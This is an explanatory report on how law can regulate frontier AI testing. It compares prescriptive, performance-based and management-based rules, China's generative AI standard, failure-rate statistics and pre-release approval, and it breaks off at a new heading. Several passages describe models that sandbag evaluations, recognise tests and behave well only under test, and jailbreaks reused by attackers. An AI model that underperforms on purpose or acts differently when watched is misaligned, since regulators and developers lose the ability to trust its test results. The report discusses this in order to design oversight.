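# Prescriptive, performance-based and management-based regulation of frontier AI testing

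## What a testing duty is and how regulation types are told apart

Prescriptive, performance-based and management-based regulation are three ways of writing a legal obligation for a firm. A prescriptive rule specifies what the firm must do. A performance-based rule specifies the result the firm must reach and lets it choose the method. A management-based rule requires the firm to analyse its own risks, write a plan to control them, follow the plan and document it. Scholars developed these categories by studying industries such as chemicals, food and energy. The categories are now relevant to frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models, because California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that address how developers test them. The two US state laws define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations.

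A testing duty is a legal obligation that concerns whether a developer evaluates a model, how it does so, or with what result. Such a duty can make evaluation compulsory but leave its technical content open. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the EU AI Act's treatment of high-risk systems in roughly those terms.

### What a developer decides when it tests a model

A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. For example, a developer might test whether a model can help a novice, someone without laboratory training, make a biological weapon. To do so, the developer has to make five decisions.

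The developer first has to define the threat, including who the novice is, what he could already learn from textbooks and a search engine, and which part of the work usually defeats people like him. A model that only repeats the textbook adds little danger. Nobody can test the threat directly, so the developer then picks substitute tasks: written questions about laboratory procedure, faulty protocols to correct, or a trial in which volunteers attempt harmless laboratory work with and without the model. Written questions are cheap to run but do not closely resemble the threat.

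The third decision is how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities, a process called elicitation. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may score near zero if the testers simply ask, and much higher once they remove the refusals, give it search tools or let it try again. A model that succeeds at a task in 20% of independent attempts has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Which figure matters depends on the threat, since a novice who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one gains less from ten attempts than an expert would. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) cites work showing that frontier models can also underperform on evaluations they recognise, which researchers call sandbagging.

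The last two decisions are the threshold and the response. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers further safeguards when a model reaches it. The developer might respond by filtering biology questions, guarding the model against theft, or holding back the release. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published policies with thresholds for their own deployments. A law can fix any one of the five decisions and leave the other four to the developer, so saying only that a law "requires testing" conveys very little.

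### Planning, acting and output

The usual way to separate the three types is by the stage of a firm's work at which the law intervenes, following *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003). A firm plans, acts and produces outputs, some of them harmful. Prescriptive rules, which Coglianese and Lazer call technology-based, intervene when the firm acts, performance-based rules at the output, and management-based rules at the planning stage. Coglianese and Lazer thought management-based rules effective where firms differ widely and regulators find outputs hard to monitor.

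Coglianese's *Reducing Risk with Management-Based Regulation* gives an example for each stage. A rule on the design features of a nuclear reactor governs an action. A rule limiting the flammability of building materials governs an output and leaves the choice of chemistry to the manufacturer. US food safety rules, known as HACCP (Hazards Analysis and Critical Control Points), govern planning. They require a food company to search its own processes for places where contamination could enter, and to devise ways to monitor, reduce and correct the danger. *Regulating Agencies* (Carrigan, Febrizio and Shapiro, 2020) describes a management-based rule as aimed at decisions that firms make well before the problem appears.

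Some performance standards rely on measuring outputs and others on predicting them. A monitor in a smokestack measures emissions, while a computer simulation of a nuclear plant predicts how the plant would behave in conditions that nobody wants to create. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2003), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, report both examples from a workshop of regulators and researchers. A frontier evaluation is much closer to the simulation, because it is scored before any harm occurs and the score's value depends on how well it predicts that harm.

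### The National Academies grid

The stage model leaves out how much of a problem a rule addresses. In 2018, a National Academies committee on safety in high-hazard industries added that dimension in *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*. (The National Academies advise the US government on science and engineering.) The committee's grid has one axis for whether a rule commands a means (an action to take or avoid) or an end (a result to achieve or avoid). The other axis is whether the rule is narrow, or "micro", and aimed at one contributor to the problem, or broad, or "macro", and aimed at the problem itself.

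| | Means: the rule commands an action | Ends: the rule commands a result |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow (micro) | Prescriptive regulation: install a particular type of valve; build a pipeline from a specified grade of steel | Performance-based regulation: keep sulphur dioxide emissions within a limit; show that everyone can leave a building in a set time |
| Broad (macro) | Management-based regulation: analyse threats and risks; run a safety management programme and revise it at intervals | General duties and liability: keep the workplace free from recognised hazards; avoid a transport accident |

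US vehicle regulation shows the difference between narrow and broad rules. The federal road safety agency has issued hundreds of standards on factors such as lighting, braking and stability, and each deals with one factor in crashes almost in isolation. The same agency's fuel economy rules set an average for a manufacturer's whole fleet and let the manufacturer decide on weight, engines and aerodynamics.

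The fuel economy rule also shows that the grid and the three types do not match exactly. The National Academies use it to illustrate a broad rule, while Carrigan and colleagues treat it as a prominent example of a performance standard. Both descriptions are correct, because the rule specifies a numerical result, which is enough to make it performance-based under the definition above, and that result is broad.

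Management-based rules belong in the grid's "means" column because they command an action, planning, and the firm may not substitute another. People tend to group them with performance-based rules because both leave a firm room to choose its technology. In 2002, for example, the US Office of Pipeline Safety described a new rule on managing the integrity of pipelines as "performance-based", although a duty on operators to set up integrity programmes is management-based on this grid. In AI policy, the same types go by several names. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) gives "outcomes-based" and "principles-based" as other names for performance-based regulation, and "process-oriented", "risk-based" and "enforced self-regulation" as other names for management-based regulation. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) applies the grid to AI, using "guardrails" for the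 two narrow cells and "leash" for management-based regulation.

The type of regulation also does not determine how much freedom a firm has in practice. If only one method can currently achieve the required result, a rule that specifies the result leaves the firm no more choice than a rule that specifies the method, as Coglianese (2019) told a meeting of US pipeline safety committees in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*.

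### Disclosure rules and general duties

A disclosure rule requires a firm to publish or report information. The standard US example is the Toxics Release Inventory, which since the 1980s has made companies publicly report their releases of toxic substances. A plant with enormous releases complies as long as it reports them. Pressure to reduce them comes from neighbours, customers and employees, and sometimes from embarrassment. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) recounts that some managers were shocked to find their companies at or near the top of the first list of polluters, and that this led to goal-setting and monitoring inside their firms.

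The National Academies place disclosure rules on the grid by purpose, counting a rule meant to inform consumers as narrow means and one meant to make the firm notice its own contribution to the problem as broad means. This approach is defensible but hard to apply to statutes, because one clause often has several purposes, and Carrigan and colleagues list four common ones. Treating disclosure as a separate category is easier. A clause that says only "publish your evaluation results" does not oblige the developer to get a good result, and it may not oblige the developer to run a test unless another clause does.

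General duties occupy the last cell of the grid. The US Occupational Safety and Health Act tells employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Liability for damage works in a similar way. Both can lead firms to take precautions that the law doesn't specify, such as putting out wet-floor signs. A developer that faced liability for a biological attack might test its models for the same reason. But liability comes only after the harm, and a firm may think the harm will never happen or know that bankruptcy caps what it can lose. The National Academies consider penalties after the fact unacceptable as the only control where the harm could be catastrophic.

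If a regulator requires test results before a product can go ahead, the regime is one of approval, but the standard for approval can be of any type.

### Rules about the test and rules about the model

The grid does not settle how to classify testing duties, because one test can fall at all three of Coglianese and Lazer's stages. Running an evaluation is an action by the developer, its score looks like an output, and the score then informs planning. A rule's type therefore depends on whether it governs the test or the model.

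A performance-based rule can set a required result for either the test or the model. "Detect this ability with 90% reliability" applies to the test, which must flag at least nine of every ten models that have the ability. "Do not release above this score" applies to the model. A developer with an excellent test can comply with the first rule and still release a model that the test has flagged, while a developer with a poor test can comply with the second even if its model is dangerous, because the test gives the model a low score. Prescriptive and management-based rules can also apply to either the test or the model.

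| | Governs the test | Governs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Run this set of tasks with these settings | Build in this safeguard |
| Performance-based | Detect this ability with 90% reliability | Do not release above this score |
| Management-based | Write and follow a plan for evaluating models | Write and follow a plan for controlling the risks of models |

A milder form of this problem exists in older regulation. A rule may require workers to wear protective equipment that has passed a set test for fire and impact resistance. The National Academies count this as a mixture, because wearing the equipment is a means and passing the test is an end. Nuclear safety is closer to the AI case. A regulator can set an overall level of safety for a plant, which is a performance standard, but prescribe in detail the modelling method the operator must use to demonstrate it, which makes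 the rule prescriptive about the test. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead warn that this could bring back many of the shortcomings of prescription, especially where the regulator must also approve the simulation. Any pass mark for a frontier model needs some agreed way of producing the score, so it also tends to combine a performance standard with a prescribed test.

A rule can also govern a model's behavior without requiring any evaluation. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a law might require a chatbot to answer a request for self-harm instructions with information about a crisis hotline. A developer would probably test for this, but one that never tested could still comply, because the clause governs what the chatbot does.

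### Three questions for sorting a clause

Labels are unreliable, and a statute's preamble often describes its aims more than its commands. Three questions sort most clauses:

1. What conduct or state of affairs breaches the clause?
2. Who wrote the standard that the firm must meet?
3. What evidence would prove the breach?

The regulation types apply to single clauses, because one statute usually contains several types. For example, Section 112(r) of the US Clean Air Act, on chemical accidents, contains both a general duty to design and maintain a safe facility and a detailed planning duty.

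A rule is prescriptive when proving a breach means showing that the firm did not do the specific thing the rule requires. For example, a regulator may write a standard that requires a company to build its pipeline from a specified grade of steel. The company breaches the rule if it uses another grade, even if the pipeline has never leaked. A sample of the pipe or the purchase records would prove the breach.

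The planning duty in section 112(r), by contrast, requires chemical facilities to inventory their hazardous chemicals, develop scenarios for catastrophic accidents, and write and implement a prevention plan. Congress wrote these steps, but each facility writes most of the content of the standard it must meet. This shared authorship is the surest sign of a management-based rule. A facility is in breach if it skips a step or ignores its plan, and the evidence comes from comparing its paperwork with what its staff actually do. An explosion would prompt an inspection, but it would not prove a breach.

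Small differences in a law's wording change what counts as a breach. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 requires firms to analyse how they use toxic chemicals and develop plans to use less. A state-authorised planner must certify that each plan meets the statutory criteria. The Act does not require firms to carry out their plans, so a firm that writes a good plan and never acts on it has broken no rule. A chemical facility that did the same would breach section 112(r). Both laws are commonly called management-based, although the full definition includes a duty to follow the plan, which the Massachusetts Act lacks.

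Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead give the example of a performance-based rule about plants beside railway tracks. The tight version requires that vegetation remain at least three feet from the track. The regulator sets the standard, and a breach, such as a bush at two feet, can be proved with a tape measure however the railway prunes. The loose version requires that vegetation not "become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility". It is still performance-based, since it names a result and no method, but it is harder to say who sets the standard. The regulator wrote the words, the railway decides what they mean when it sends out a crew, and an inspector or a court decides again afterwards. A clause that asks a developer for "appropriate" testing divides responsibility for setting the standard in much the same way.

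## Prescriptive rules that fix the test method

A prescriptive testing rule specifies the test method rather than relying on a vague word like "appropriate". The regulator chooses a test it believes will reveal a danger and describes it in enough detail for any competent developer to run it the same way. The developer runs the test and keeps records, and an inspector compares the records with the rule. The inspector does not have to judge whether the model is dangerous or whether the test is a good one, because the regulator chose the test when it wrote the rule.

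Fixing the test method in a rule only works if the regulator knows which test reveals the danger. Developers must also be similar enough for one test to suit them all, and the technology must change slowly enough for the test to stay useful until the next revision. But developers know in advance what they must do to comply, and their compliance doesn't depend on an inspector's opinion. Checking compliance is also easy, since counting the questions in a file takes little expertise. If every developer runs the same test, the regulator can also compare results and notice when one model stands out.

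### A clause for the biological-weapon example

A prescriptive clause on whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon might read:

> Before releasing a frontier model, the developer shall test it on the 200 four-option multiple-choice questions on laboratory virology in Schedule 1. The developer shall run ten independent attempts at each question. Two people with doctorates in microbiology shall supervise the test, and the developer shall keep the full record for five years.

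An inspector could check compliance with the rule in an afternoon by confirming that there are 2,000 answers and two doctorates. A developer that asked only 199 of the questions would violate the rule.

But a developer could comply fully without learning what its model can do when it doesn't refuse. The clause does not specify which version of the model to test, so the developer may test the one it plans to release, which refuses questions about dangerous viruses. After 2,000 refusals, it would file a score of zero, and the test would not have measured the ability available to a user who later finds a way around the refusals.

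The clause also lets the developer choose how to score the ten attempts. A model that has no knowledge of virology and picks answers at random from four options will score about 25% if the developer averages the attempts. If the developer instead counts a question as solved when any of the ten attempts is right, the same model will score about 94% (1 − 0.75^10).

The regulator could repair these two faults by requiring a version of the model without refusals and fixing the scoring. The choice of task is harder to repair. Multiple-choice questions mostly test knowledge that a novice could look up, while the novice's real difficulty may be handling cells and equipment. Doctorates in microbiology help the supervisors recognise a correct answer but not draw out a model's abilities. Each repair also ties the rule more closely to the testing techniques of the year it was written. For example, a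 clause written for a chatbot would miss what a model can do when it searches the literature and runs software for hours.

Even if this clause were perfectly written, it would govern only the test, so a developer could still release a model that answered every question correctly.

### China's generative AI standard

China has come closest to a rule of this kind. Under its Interim Measures of July 2023, companies that offer the public generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a safety assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, describes how to do the assessment. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) followed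 as national standard GB/T 45654-2025 and took effect on 1 November 2025.

Both texts list the same 31 risks, which include inciting subversion of the state, discrimination, infringing copyright and giving grossly inaccurate medical information. To test for them, a company writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the others. The company draws at least 1,000 questions at random, puts them to the model, and has people check the answers for the listed risks. It also checks answers with keywords or classification software. At least 90% of the answers must contain none of the risks.

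A separate test covers refusals. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, culture and religion. It then samples 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

These rules combine a prescribed method with pass marks, and the 2025 standard changed the balance between them.

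| Requirement | Type | 2024 document | 2025 national standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated monthly | Prescriptive | Recommended ("should") | Reference appendix |
| Random sample of at least 1,000 questions | Prescriptive | Required ("shall") | Reference appendix |
| At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks | Performance-based | Required | Required, in the main text |
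| Refusal banks of at least 500 questions each | Prescriptive | Partly recommended, partly required | Reference appendix |
| Refusal rates of at least 95% and at most 5% | Performance-based | Required | Reference appendix |

The main text of the 2025 standard keeps the 90% mark and refers to the appendix for the test method. As written, the output test is now closer to a performance-based rule with a suggested method than to a prescriptive rule. The 2024 document already allowed some flexibility, since a company could depart from a measure if it proved that its own was equally safe.

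The standard is also only recommended. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer of the May 2024 draft, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, described the standard as not legally binding but likely to matter in practice, because companies use it to prepare their filings.

#### What the test can miss

The 90% pass mark applies to all 31 risks combined. If a bank of 2,000 questions contains 50 on the promotion of terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model that gave a forbidden answer to all 25 would lose about 2.5 percentage points and could still pass.

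The questions are also simple. Bit Wise pointed out that the draft's output tests did not require red teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to trick the model into giving a forbidden answer. A model could therefore pass by refusing a direct question about the Tiananmen Square protests, yet answer it when a user claimed to be studying foreign misinformation. The final version also tests output with questions from the bank. Bit Wise added that tricks this simple did not work on Chinese chatbots on the market, partly because companies also monitor what users type and what the model replies.

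Specialised agencies now help some AI companies train their chatbots to pass the test, according to a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report summarised in TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*. Some of that training may make a model safer by the government's standards, since the rule is meant to make chatbots refuse more forbidden questions. But the more closely the training follows the expected questions, the less a pass reveals about how the model handles others.

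A pass also provides no information about the biological-weapon example. The 2024 document told companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help create biological or chemical weapons, but set no test for any of these dangers. The 2025 standard does not mention biological weapons at all. TC260 covers the loss of human control over AI in a separate document, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

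#### How the rules work in practice

Companies may hire an outside agency to run the assessment, but Bit Wise reported in 2024, citing industry insiders, that almost all did it themselves. The 2024 document required three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, to sign an in-house report.

The regulator runs its own tests in addition to relying on the report, according to Chinese lawyers interviewed between April and June 2024 for Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. The company gives the authorities test accounts before launch, and after their tests it may have to adjust the model and try again, sometimes over several rounds. This makes the filing resemble approval regulation. The authorities do not publish what they test, but the people Bit Wise interviewed agreed that political and other forbidden content came first.

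The numbers in the standard also turned out to be minimums. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97%, because provincial regulators often demanded more than the standard did. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a Wall Street Journal report of July 2024 that put the demand at 20,000 to 70,000 questions. If these accounts are right, Chinese developers have had less certainty than a prescriptive rule is supposed to give.

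Nevertheless, the system handles many services. By August 2024, 190 models had completed the filing, and one lawyer told Bit Wise that the regulator was struggling to keep up. The total had reached 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's public notice of completed filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

Few results are comparable because each company writes its own questions. A score of 92% at one company may reflect an easier question bank than the same score at another. Outsiders also rarely see the scores. China Economic Review (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 and found published safety results for only 31. Companies may have tested many of the others privately, and the filing rules require some companies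 to test.

A common test would make comparison easier. Chinese authorities have started to build a state-led safety benchmark, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). If the regulator made it compulsory, the benchmark would be more prescriptive than the current standard, because the state would choose the questions as well as the size of the question bank.

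### The case against fixed rules

Coglianese and Crum argue that AI is too varied and changeable for fixed rules to be the main form of regulation. A regulator that writes a prescriptive rule has to generalise, which works when the regulated products are fairly stable and the causes of harm are well understood. AI products differ in their design, training data and uses, and developers keep changing them. Developers also know more about their products than regulators do.

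Coglianese and Crum's main example is a ban on using race as a variable in AI systems. A developer could obey the ban while its model continued to discriminate, because the model can learn the same pattern from zip codes, which often correlate with race. They add that the ban could backfire if it stopped developers from looking for hidden discrimination in their models. Similarly, the developer in the virology example follows the rule exactly, but the danger remains.

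Much of their case concerns AI as a whole, from self-driving cars to social media, and part of it is weaker for a rule that covers one threat from one class of model. Few companies train frontier models, and the laboratory skills a novice needs to make a given pathogen change little between model releases. But the models change quickly, so a test that separates dangerous models from safe ones this year may not do so next year.

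Cybench, a test of hacking ability, stayed informative about the strongest models for only about 18 months. Researchers at Stanford University released it in August 2024 with 40 exercises from professional-level hacking competitions, and the best model they tested solved 17.5% of them without step-by-step guidance. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the exercises it was given when allowed 30 attempts at each, and that such tests could no longer track progress.

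A regulator that had written Cybench into a rule in 2024 would have had trouble replacing it in time. In China, the national standard took effect 20 months after TC260 released its document, and the main numbers in the output tests did not change. A test that the best models have outgrown can still help clear weaker ones, because a model that fails easy exercises is unlikely to manage hard ones. But for the most capable models, a near-perfect score shows only that their ability has reached the top of the scale.

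The Chinese texts fix the form of the test and have companies update their questions at least once a month. This can keep the questions current, but companies decide their content, so the regulator loses the comparability that a fixed set of questions would provide. New questions also will not help if the question-and-answer format itself stops revealing what a model can do.

Coglianese and Crum accept some prescriptive rules within a broader management-based regime, where the risk is specific and the best technical practice is already clear. They also think an AI-assisted car brake can reasonably be held to the same performance test as any other brake, because braking is a narrow, well-defined task. In the biological-weapon example, a regulator could require developers to test a version of the model that does not refuse requests, report the number of attempts and the scoring method, and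 keep the full record. These requirements would apply whether the test used a quiz, a faulty protocol or a laboratory trial, so they should remain useful for longer than any list of questions.

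## Performance-based rules that fix the result

A regulator may know what outcome it wants to prevent even if it does not know which test will stay useful. A performance-based rule specifies that outcome in law and lets the firm choose how to avoid it. For car exhaust, the regulator sets a maximum level of emissions and measures what leaves the tailpipe. A carmaker can meet the limit by adjusting the fuel mixture, building a lighter car or fitting a pollution control device.

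Performance-based rules let firms find the cheapest way to comply and change it as technology improves. US administrations of both parties have told agencies to prefer such rules, but the evidence for doing so is thin. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead looked for systematic studies comparing performance standards with other kinds of rule and found none. Fourteen years later, Coglianese still called the supposed superiority of performance standards "largely theoretical" in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017), which summarises his article *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. He had already described one expensive failure in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2015). New Zealand's performance-based building rules contributed to a crisis involving up to nearly 90,000 leaky and mouldy buildings.

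Coglianese's main reservation is that a performance-based rule works only as well as the regulator can monitor the outcome. An inspector can measure a car's emissions at the tailpipe, but the outcome that matters most for a frontier model is a catastrophe that has not happened, which the regulator cannot measure directly.

### Loose wording and numerical limits

The Code of Hammurabi set one of the earliest known performance standards when it told builders to make the walls of a house solid. New York's legislature used similarly loose wording in 2025, when it voted to ban the release of frontier models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A loose standard covers dangers that nobody listed, and a developer cannot satisfy it just by training a model to meet a numerical target. But neither the developer nor the inspector can be sure in advance what the standard allows. At the workshop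 that Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead describe, participants said that regulators accustomed to simple prescriptive rules often disliked having so much discretion, and that firms disliked giving it to them.

A numerical limit is clear, but someone has to choose the number. The regulator could start from the level of risk that society should accept, but it would then need to know how harm rises with the thing it measures. Scientists have at least rough estimates of how air pollution affects health, but nobody has a comparable estimate of how expected deaths rise with a model's score on a virology test. The regulator could instead start from what known technology can achieve, by looking at the safest models on the market. That is easier, but it may mean accepting a danger only because no developer yet knows how to remove it.

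### From a biological attack to a test score

In the biological-weapon example, the outcome to prevent is easy to state:

> A developer shall not release a frontier model that helps a novice kill people with a biological weapon.

An inspector could prove a breach of this clause only after an attack, and only by showing that the model had helped. To enforce the clause before release, the regulator has to define a breach by something it can observe at that stage.

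| What the clause limits | Possible wording | How anyone would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Nobody shall use the model in a biological attack that kills more than 50 people | Wait for an attack and investigate it |
| Risk | The release shall not raise the yearly chance of such an attack by more than 1 in 10,000 | Estimate how many people would try, what they lack and what else would stop them |
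| Ability | Novices with the model shall succeed at harmless stand-in laboratory work no more than one percentage point more often than novices without it | Run a controlled trial with volunteers |
| Test score | The model shall answer fewer than 40% of the questions in Schedule 1 correctly | Run the questions and count |

Each step down the table makes the clause easier to check but adds an assumption. A limit on risk assumes that someone can estimate the chance of a rare event with many causes. Replacing risk with ability assumes that a lack of skill, rather than of materials or motive, prevents attacks now. A test score is useful only if a model that answers questions well also coaches a novice well.

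A regulator might prefer to limit how much a model improves people's ability, but even a simple trial to measure this has to be large. Suppose 5% of novices succeed whether or not they use the model. To rule out an increase of one percentage point with 95% confidence, the trial needs about 2,600 volunteers in each group. A developer that releases a new model every few months would struggle to run such a trial for each release, so the law would probably end up limiting the model's test score instead.

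The 40% limit could then be wrong in either direction. A model that scores 35% might still be good at spotting a novice's mistakes from photographs of his work. One that scores 60% might be harmless if its users always get stuck on handling the cells.

Drug regulators make similar substitutions. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain in *An FDA for AI?* that regulators in some areas of medicine now approve most or all new drugs on "surrogate endpoints", such as tumour growth instead of patient survival. A regulator can later check a surrogate against what happens to thousands of patients, although companies do not always do the follow-up. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008 and had completed 26 of them five years later. There is no comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks against which to check a test score.

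A developer that predicts its own model's safety can also mislead itself. One participant in the workshop warned of "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm presents its data so that its approach looks good, though a disinterested reader would see problems. A developer could do this without lying, for example by recruiting unusually clumsy volunteers or by stopping too early when trying to draw out the model's abilities.

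A firm can also meet a limit on a single number by making its product worse in ways the limit doesn't measure. US regulators once required medicine bottles that children could not open. Adults found the bottles hard to open too, and The Regulatory Review recounts that some left them open, increasing the risk of poisoning. Regulators later added a standard for how easily adults could open them. A developer could likewise meet a biology limit by making its model refuse every question about viruses, including those from vaccine researchers. China's standard addresses this by also limiting how often a model may refuse acceptable questions.

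### How many clean trials a low failure rate takes

Suppose the regulator requires that fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests for help with a biological weapon get past a model's safeguards and receive usable help. The developer sends the model many such requests, and the model refuses them all.

If the model fails with probability p on each request, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

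(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need about 47,000 trials to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

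The test can also fail models that comply. A model that fails once in 20,000 requests is twice as safe as the law requires, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would have to be about 28 times safer than the law requires.

Software can cheaply send a chatbot 30,000 requests and grade most of the answers, but nobody can run 30,000 laboratory trials with volunteers. Running 300 trials without a success would show only that fewer than 1 in 100 novices succeed. Even the stricter limit of 1 in 10,000 might not be low enough for a popular model. If users made a million dangerous requests a year, that failure rate would mean about 100 harmful answers.

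### Why test trials differ from real use

The rule of three assumes independent trials drawn from the same population as real use, and tests of AI models rarely meet either condition. A developer that needs 30,000 trials will probably write 100 questions and run each of them 300 times. Attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is only 0.1, the standard correction from survey sampling divides 30,000 by 1 + 299 × 0.1, which leaves the equivalent of about 970 independent trials. That many trials support a limit of about 1 in 320 rather than 1 in 10,000.

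The test's writers also supply its questions, while real requests come from everyone who uses the model. Coglianese and Crum think the wide variety of uses for general-purpose models will make performance tests harder to apply to them than to narrow tools. Users may also connect a model to new software after it passes, much as a building's owner may change its use after the fire inspection.

Malicious users make the difference larger because they do not pick requests at random. An attacker who fails 10,000 times can reuse the one wording that works and share it with others. The safeguards then fail nearly every time for anyone who has that wording.

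According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), government, private and in-house testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of its model Fable 5 before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards very broadly. Anthropic still expected someone to find one eventually. That was sensible, because the testers had learned that a universal jailbreak was hard to find, but not how often one would turn up once many more people were looking.

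### Volkswagen's emissions test

US law limited the nitrogen oxides that a diesel car could emit, and the regulator tested compliance in a laboratory. Coglianese and Nash describe in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* how Volkswagen programmed its engines to meet the limit during the test and then switch to a mode that gave more power and better fuel economy but polluted more. The cars' computers apparently detected the laboratory's monitoring equipment. On the road, emissions reached up to 40 times the legal limit.

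Volkswagen's deception lasted nearly seven years. The Regulatory Review reports that it was discovered because a small non-profit paid a university researcher to test two of the company's cars on the road.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had seen a similar case in the 1990s. Its test for heavy truck engines covered more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque and averaged the results. The engines passed, but after some time on the open road, their computers allegedly changed the fuel mix to make the engines more responsive. Coglianese and Nash put the excess emissions at more than a million tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths. The manufacturers disputed the EPA's claim that they had installed illegal "defeat devices" but settled for $83 million.

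In both cases the EPA had a clear limit and a repeatable test, but an engine's computer could detect when it was being tested. Firms can also exploit a narrow test without cheating. The first US air bag standard used crash-test dummies the size of an average man, and manufacturers designed air bags to protect people of that size. These air bags killed children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents, until regulators required dummies of several sizes.

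### Models that recognise tests

A frontier model can also tell some tests from real use without being programmed to. In experiments published in 2025, the best frontier models sorted records of tests from records of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people did. Developers have also reported models writing in their reasoning that a task looks like a test. Some models act differently when they recognise a test, including by underperforming on it, though recognition alone does not prove that a model will act differently.

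This can make a pass mark meaningless even with a very large sample. Suppose a model gives forbidden help in 1 of every 1,000 real requests but recognises 90% of test questions as tests and always refuses those. Its failure rate in the test will be about 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the real rate, and running more trials won't close that gap.

Tests of ability have the same weakness. If a model can answer 60% of the virology questions but recognises half of them as a test and deliberately gets those wrong, it will score 30% and pass under the 40% limit, although its real ability is well above it.

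A regulator could follow car emissions law, which bans defeat devices, and forbid developers to train a model to act differently under test. This rule would cover developers who did so deliberately, but it would be harder to apply if the model had learned the difference from its training data, since the developer might not know about it. Testers can also make their tests look more like ordinary use, though a more capable model may detect smaller clues.

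Monitoring a model after release is the closest equivalent to Volkswagen's road test. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to study and block jailbreaks. Such monitoring can catch attempted misuse before it causes harm, but it starts only after the release that a pass mark was supposed to control.

### Approval before release

If no single score can be trusted, a regulator could look at all the evidence and decide case by case whether a developer may go ahead. The best-known example of this approval regulation is how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates new medicines.

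The regulator's veto makes the testing stronger, because a firm that expects the regulator to be harder to convince than its own managers will run more tests. A drug company also depends on future products for much of its profit, so it has good reason to behave well with the regulators who will judge those products.

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make this work for medicines and find that frontier AI meets few of them well.

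| Condition | New medicines | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator can identify the product | A registered molecule | Further training or added tools can change a model's risks after approval |
| The regulator can identify the firms | A known sponsor files for approval | A few well-known developers for now, though cheaper training could bring in many more |
| Tests measure known harms | Established measures exist for harms such as liver damage | No established indicators of catastrophic risk exist |
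| The regulator can see the testing | Companies register drugs under study, and outside hospitals take part in trials | Developers disclose and document their tests unevenly |
| The regulator can see the development | Insurers and licensed doctors make an unapproved drug hard to sell unnoticed | Large training runs need large data centres, but small or foreign laboratories may escape notice |

They think the lack of well-defined risks is perhaps the most important obstacle. Regulators of medicines know most of what can go wrong and can observe it in large samples. Tests of AI models, like stress tests of banks, tend to cover scenarios that people have already imagined. Regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis but did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

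A veto at release could also come too late. A drug that fails its trials can sit on a shelf without endangering anyone, but someone could steal a model before its developer applies to release it. A regulator might therefore have to approve large training runs as well.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of an approval system. US drug regulation took decades to develop. The 1906 law gave the government no veto over medicines, review before sale began in the 1930s, and Congress required proof of effectiveness in 1962. But Carpenter and Ezell also see a danger in learning gradually, because the first serious failure of a frontier model could be hard to recover from.

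### Federal release decisions in 2026

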